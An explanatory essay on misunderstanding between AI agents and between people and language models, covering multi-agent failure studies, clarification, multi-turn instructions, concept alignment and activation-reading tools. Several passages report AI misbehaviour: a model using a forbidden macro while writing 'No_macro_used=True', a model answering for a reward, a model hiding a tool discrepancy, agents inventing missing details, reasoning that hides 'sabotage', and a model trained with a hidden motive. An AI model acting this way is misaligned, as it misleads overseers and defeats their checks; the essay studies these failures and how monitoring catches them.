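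Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined 242 of the records in the misalignment category. They looked for cases where one agent acted without properly considering another's role, knowledge, beliefs or intentions, and where the record showed what the first agent should have done instead. They found 39 such cases (16 per cent). In one, the agents confused an account password with an access token. In another, an agent wrote a time of day in a field that accepts only a whole number of hours.

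The true share could be higher, because Ishfaq and Melo excluded 21 cases as ambiguous. Counting all of those would raise it to 25 per cent. It could also be lower, because they set aside another 258 records after judging, from a sample of eight, that the problem seemed to lie in the exchange between an agent and a tool that only runs code. If none of those records concerned what another agent knew or meant, the share would fall to 8 per cent. Their criteria also cover more than misunderstood meaning, since an agent can overlook what another agent knows without misreading a word.

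*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. The agents used openly available models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and worked on programming tasks and questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other fields. In most debates, each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own, for up to five rounds.

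For the non-programming questions, the researchers compared the failures with 500 debates that ended correctly.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
| Premature agreement | 20% | 71% |
| Errors of reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Errors in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Persistent wrong framing is when a group of agents keeps misreading a question even though a correction was available. This is partly a problem of meaning, but an unusual one, because the agents may share an interpretation that differs from that of the person who asked the question. Their agreement then hides the error. Pitre and colleagues found that once agents had agreed on a wrong interpretation, further discussion often preserved it.

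The gap between 8 and 60 per cent probably overstates how much wrong framing contributes to failure. An error that persists after correction is more likely to remain at the end of the debate, so the label is bound to go with wrong answers. The researchers also had a language model label the debates and told it to explain the failure in failed debates, but only to list any errors in successful ones. The gap is large, though, and they recommend interpreting only large differences.

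The agents corrected misread questions and mismatched interpretations more easily than they recovered from premature agreement. Letting agents retrieve text as evidence helped most, cutting the failure rate from 75 to 36 per cent on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agents failed because none of them had the necessary information.

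These studies suggest that most failures in such teams come from missing evidence or from how the group reaches a decision, and that fewer come from agents misinterpreting each other. They do not support an exact figure, because neither set of categories was designed to separate misinterpretation from other causes. They may also miss misinterpretations that did no visible damage, like those in Sun and colleagues' handover notes.

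### Clarifying questions between agents

People usually deal with an unclear message by asking about it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a module that does this for LLM agents. It checks each message passed between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to word it.

To design AgentAsk, the researchers first had annotators classify the errors in agents' messages, using 824 logs of agents at work. They found four types. The table compares each type's share of the errors in the logs with its share in later tests, and gives the share that AgentAsk settled with a single question.

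| Type of error | Example | Share in logs | Share in tests | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message omits a unit or a condition | 29% | 37% | 83% |
| Signal corruption | An agent passes on a wrong result | 37% | 31% | 75% |
| Referential drift | Agents use one name for different things | 27% | 21% | 58% |
| Capability gap | The task does not suit the agent | 7% | 12% | 50% |

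Referential drift is the only type that is always about meaning. Some data gaps also lead to misinterpretation, since an agent that receives a number without a unit may assume the wrong unit. Misunderstood meaning therefore accounts for at least a fifth to a quarter of these errors, a larger share than under Ishfaq and Melo's strict criteria.

AgentAsk runs on a small model with 4 billion parameters. It first learned from examples of a stronger model's questions, then from rewards for correct final answers and for questions that made a second one unnecessary, and from penalties for asking too often. Lin and colleagues added it to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, it rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

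The small module was much cheaper than GPT-5. In one system, it raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.3 to 94.9 per cent while adding 8 per cent to the running time and 5 per cent to the cost. GPT-5 reached 95.1 per cent but added 29 per cent to the time and 34 per cent to the cost.

The gains were modest but appeared in every system and on every test. It is less clear that they came from resolving misunderstandings. The working agents used GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than GPT-5, so some of GPT-5's advantage may come from spotting wrong results. The measure of success is also lenient, because it counts an error as settled if the module judges that no further question is needed. If two agents use the same name for different things and the answer repeats that name, the module could stop asking too soon. Even by this measure, the module did worse on referential drift than on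 missing data or wrong results.

A question also has to reach someone who knows the answer. If the sender forgot to include a condition, the data gap is easy to fill. If no agent on the team ever knew the condition, the agents have to get it from a person, document or instrument outside the team.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant. A contractor asks a chatbot for two nights in a hotel near a conference, and the chatbot passes a form to a booking agent. Without safeguards, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. With safeguards, it stops when it finds the departure airport and cabin class fields empty, and has the chatbot ask the contractor for those details.

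This case is easy because the booking agent can see from the empty fields that it lacks information. If the chatbot had made the assumption about head office and filled in the airport itself, the form would have looked complete. For such cases, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording both each message and what each agent inferred from it. An investigator could then use the log to find which agent first supplied the airport, although the log would not prevent the wrong booking.

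## Instructions and reports between people and AI systems

The booking agent detected that the departure airport was missing because the form had an empty field for it. A request typed to a chatbot has no such fields, so the model has to infer that something is missing and then decide whether to ask, guess or give a general answer.

### How often language models ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared three collections of English conversations. People talked to OpenAI's models in WildChat and Bing Chat, and to a person playing the assistant in MultiWOZ. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each turn and checked a sample by hand. The labels included clarification, which clears up something ambiguous, and follow-up, which builds on the other party's last turn by asking for more.

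| | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than people to clarify, but this figure compares the models with their users. The people who played the assistant clarified as rarely as the models, so the figure does not show that a person in the model's place would clarify more often. The tasks also differed between the collections. The follow-ups and the overlong answers are better evidence of a difference. Users also corrected or reworded something in up to 23 per cent of their turns with models, compared with up to 7 per cent when a person played the assistant.

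To test models directly, the researchers selected 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a program to predict from a request alone whether the user would go on to correct, clarify or extend it, and kept requests for which its prediction was correct and had high confidence. A model passed if it asked the right kind of question when one was needed and answered without asking when none was. Seven models averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from random choice. They correctly handled 96 per cent of the requests that needed no question, but only 2 per cent of those that needed one.

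The test is rather harsh. One request that supposedly needs clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", though many people would be content with a general answer. Prompting helped a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 per cent with the prediction program deciding when to tell it to ask a question. The gain might be smaller on other requests, because a program of the same kind had selected the ones in the test.

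A model that answers an ambiguous question without asking for clarification may have missed the ambiguity, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When they asked ten models whether each question was ambiguous, most recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the same models to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but made them seek clarification even less often.

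Part of this gap comes from the study's design. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60 to 80 per cent overstates how well they recognised ambiguity. In the second task, they were told to answer. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Still, *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites similar findings from other tests. In one, ten models asked for clarification too rarely, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. In another, agents missing a detail they needed to use a tool tended to make it up.

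### Instructions given over several turns

Users often supply missing details later without being asked. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use these details. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics.

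One of the problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model given the 60 and the 20, but not the melting rate, may answer three hours. Since 8 snowballs melt every hour, Jay gains a net 12 an hour, and the right answer is five hours. A model that answered early therefore has to change its answer when it is given the melting rate.

In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored an average of 39 per cent lower when they received an instruction one piece per turn than when they received it whole. Listing all the pieces in a single message lowered scores by only 5 per cent, so splitting the instruction lost little information. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for instance, fell from 93 to 46 per cent with one piece per turn, but only to 86.5 per cent with all the pieces in one message.

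Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). Scores in the good runs fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on what they had already written. The two reasoning models tested did no better. Their responses were a third longer, and longer responses tended to contain more assumptions.

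The researchers also tried repeating the user's earlier messages. GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks were as follows.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with the earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 |

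When a conversation has gone wrong, restating everything helps, but starting a new conversation with the complete instruction should help more, because the model's earlier attempts seem to keep misleading it even after it has all the information.

The simulated user only revealed the pieces, whereas a real user can object to a wrong answer. But real users may never supply all the necessary details, which is one reason Laban and colleagues think their results understate the problem.

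Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait while details are missing, then answer as it would have answered the complete instruction. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on such conversations from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. When the model wrote the examples of waiting itself, the score rose to 70.1 per cent. The model could evidently solve many of these problems already, and mainly had to learn when to wait.

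Some newer models still have trouble when details accumulate or change. In the *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tests, a user revised a price several times and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an old value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 made this mistake less often. Scores for refraining from an action were only 50 to 65 per cent. In another conversation, Grok 4.5 took into account that the user had a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to cats.

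### The argument for aligning concepts first

The cat's owner and the model both treated poisonous flowers as something to avoid, but the model did not count all the right flowers as poisonous. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that an AI system cannot reliably adopt people's values unless it also aligns its concepts with theirs. They made the case more broadly a few months later in *Concept Alignment* (2024). The argument can be set out as follows:

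1. What people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation.
2. An AI system learns what people value by interpreting what they do and say, and it does so with its own concepts.
3. If its concepts differ from theirs, it can draw the wrong conclusion about their values from perfectly good evidence.
4. Aligning a system's values with people's therefore requires aligning its concepts with theirs.

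The 2023 paper examines this in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes a person's actions and infers what the person is trying to achieve. Suppose a cook throws away all wild mushrooms because they cannot tell chanterelles from death caps. A system that can tell them apart may infer that the cook dislikes chanterelles. Seeing the cook throw away more chanterelles would make the system more confident in this wrong inference.

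Rane and colleagues propose that the system reason about the person's concepts and values together. In terms of probability, it would estimate

P(values, concepts | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, concepts) · P(values, concepts).

The system would then also consider that the cook may like chanterelles but treat all wild mushrooms alike. Both explanations predict that the cook will throw the mushrooms away, so the system needs a case in which their predictions differ, such as offering the cook chanterelles from a shop.

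This remedy shows that a system need not learn concepts before values. It can learn both together, as long as it does not assume that the person divides up the world as it does. It can also keep its own concepts, and go on distinguishing chanterelles from death caps, provided it takes into account that the cook does not. People's concepts vary too, so one can reasonably require only that the system's concepts be compatible with those of the people it works for.

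### A slightly different concept of harm

Suppose the manager of an online shop tells an AI agent to raise revenue without harming customers. The manager counts any unfair loss as harm, whether or not the customer notices it. The customer noticed the loss in every example from which the agent learned the word, so the agent treats harm as a loss that the customer notices. The manager and the agent would classify every familiar case the same way.

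Testing the agent on more cases may not reveal the difference. If the concepts differ on one case in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen cases include none of these is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

Once the agent starts making plans, the cases it deals with are no longer random, because it looks for the most profitable plan among those it classes as harmless. Small hidden fees may well be the most profitable, since customers who do not notice a fee keep buying. The agent could then choose hidden fees every time, even though such cases made up only a thousandth of the examples. Making it more obedient would not help, because it would already be following the instruction as it interprets it. Rane and colleagues warn about this kind of failure.

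Capable models may already grasp human concepts too well to make this mistake. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about hidden fees, and a current one, if asked, would very probably say that an unnoticed overcharge harms a customer. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, offers another kind of evidence in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network, but after ordinary improvements to the design, they can easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent.

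Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, models group things in ways that people can recognise, but a recognisable concept can still have a slightly different boundary from the human one. Someone who inspected the shop's agent and saw which examples activated its concept would label it "harm" and investigate no further.

Another reply to the argument is that a model may understand an instruction and still not follow it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. A model that had misunderstood "macro" would have had little reason to use one and add that line. In a simpler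 test, Claude Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when asked for one, but almost always gave an even number when also told that even numbers earned a reward.

Better concepts would not have prevented either failure. This is consistent with Rane and colleagues' argument, which claims only that shared concepts are necessary. But knowing whether a faulty concept caused a failure helps in fixing the system. If the shop's agent charges hidden fees, the manager can describe the same fees to a fresh copy of it and ask whether they are harmful. If the copy answers yes, the agent's concept was probably adequate, and a clearer definition of "harm" is unlikely to help.

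### Whether a model's words mean what readers think

Readers can also misinterpret what a model reports. In another of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. A reader would naturally assume that 491 came from the tool, when the model had calculated it itself. Anyone who had asked for the tool as an independent check would wrongly believe that it had confirmed the answer.

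Models' acknowledgements can be similarly misleading. Shaikh and colleagues found that models give them too freely, creating a false sense that the model has understood. The reasoning that some models write before answering can also use words in unusual senses, as when o3 wrote "fudge" for "sabotage", and it may leave out a good deal. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

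Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they propose coining words for human concepts that models need to learn and machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. In their trials, one new word let them control the length of a model's responses, and another made the responses more varied.

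These trials show that new words can help people steer a model. Teaching people a machine concept is harder, because someone has to explain it in existing words or through examples. Like the manager and the shop's agent, a person and a model could agree on every example and still differ on new cases. A tester could check for this the way Schoenegger and colleagues test existing terms.

### Turning internal activity into text

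Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, have developed a way to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary English. As a model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. A natural language autoencoder uses two more copies of the model to translate them:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
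3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make them more accurate.

If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the score is

1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²].

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

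A high score does not show that a description means what an English reader would take it to mean. If both copies swapped "left" and "right", for example, the round trip would hide the swap. As further checks, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their parts and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the exact wording did not carry hidden information between the two copies, but a shared swap would also survive translation into French.

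Editing the descriptions is a better test of what they mean. In the odd-number experiment, the description at one point mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. If the description had swapped the senses of "reward" and "penalty", the edit should have pushed the model towards even numbers. The test can reveal such a swap because it compares the words with the model's behaviour, which neither copy controls.

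The edits do not always work. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. Replacing the rabbit with a mouse, and changing related words, changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

Descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is processing. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could find these errors by reading the passage, but they have no similar way to check a statement about what the model was planning or assuming.

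When a tool describes a model's internal states in words, researchers look for independent evidence that the description is correct. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Researchers can also check the descriptions with a tool that works differently. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one such tool, which uses a single linear map per layer to read out the concepts in a model's middle layers instead of composing a description.

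Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much the descriptions helped in an audit. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor that could read the descriptions identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

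The method also takes a lot of compute, because it produces hundreds of tokens of text for every activation it reads. Anthropic considers it impractical for reading all of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models may leave more of their thinking out of what they write.

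### Feedback when the model knows more than the person

Even if the shop's manager cannot follow the agent's pricing plan, they know better than anyone what the instruction was supposed to mean, so a paraphrase of the instruction is still useful. An explanation of the plan is weaker evidence, because the manager may not be able to tell a sound explanation from one that only seems plausible.

Test cases are more promising, and the manager does not have to invent them. They could ask the agent which customers would pay more under the plan without noticing, then decide whether each case counts as harm. Judging a case is usually easier than thinking of one. This question could reveal the hidden fees, which a sample of 1,000 random cases has a 37 per cent chance of missing. A manager who has not thought of unnoticed losses could ask more generally for cases in which people might disagree about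 whether the plan does harm. Asking a different model as well is safer, in case the agent's concept of harm leads it to omit the important cases, though a model trained on similar text could omit the same ones.

The manager can also check results without understanding how the agent achieved them, provided that the check does not depend on the concept in doubt. Comparing the total price of the same basket before and after the change would expose the fees, while counting complaints would miss them because customers do not complain about fees they have not noticed. Similarly, when an AI system produces a proof too long for anyone to follow, mathematicians can use a proof checker to confirm that every step is valid, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

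If the plan could do lasting damage, the manager can first have the agent apply it to a copy of last month's orders, so that no customer is charged. This would reveal a hidden fee, but not an effect that takes a year to appear, such as customers losing trust in the shop. Descriptions of the agent's internal activity could suggest where else to look. Any mention of customers overlooking a fee would be a good reason to examine the bills, but the lack of one would be little reassurance, because the auditor in Anthropic's test often missed the hidden motive.
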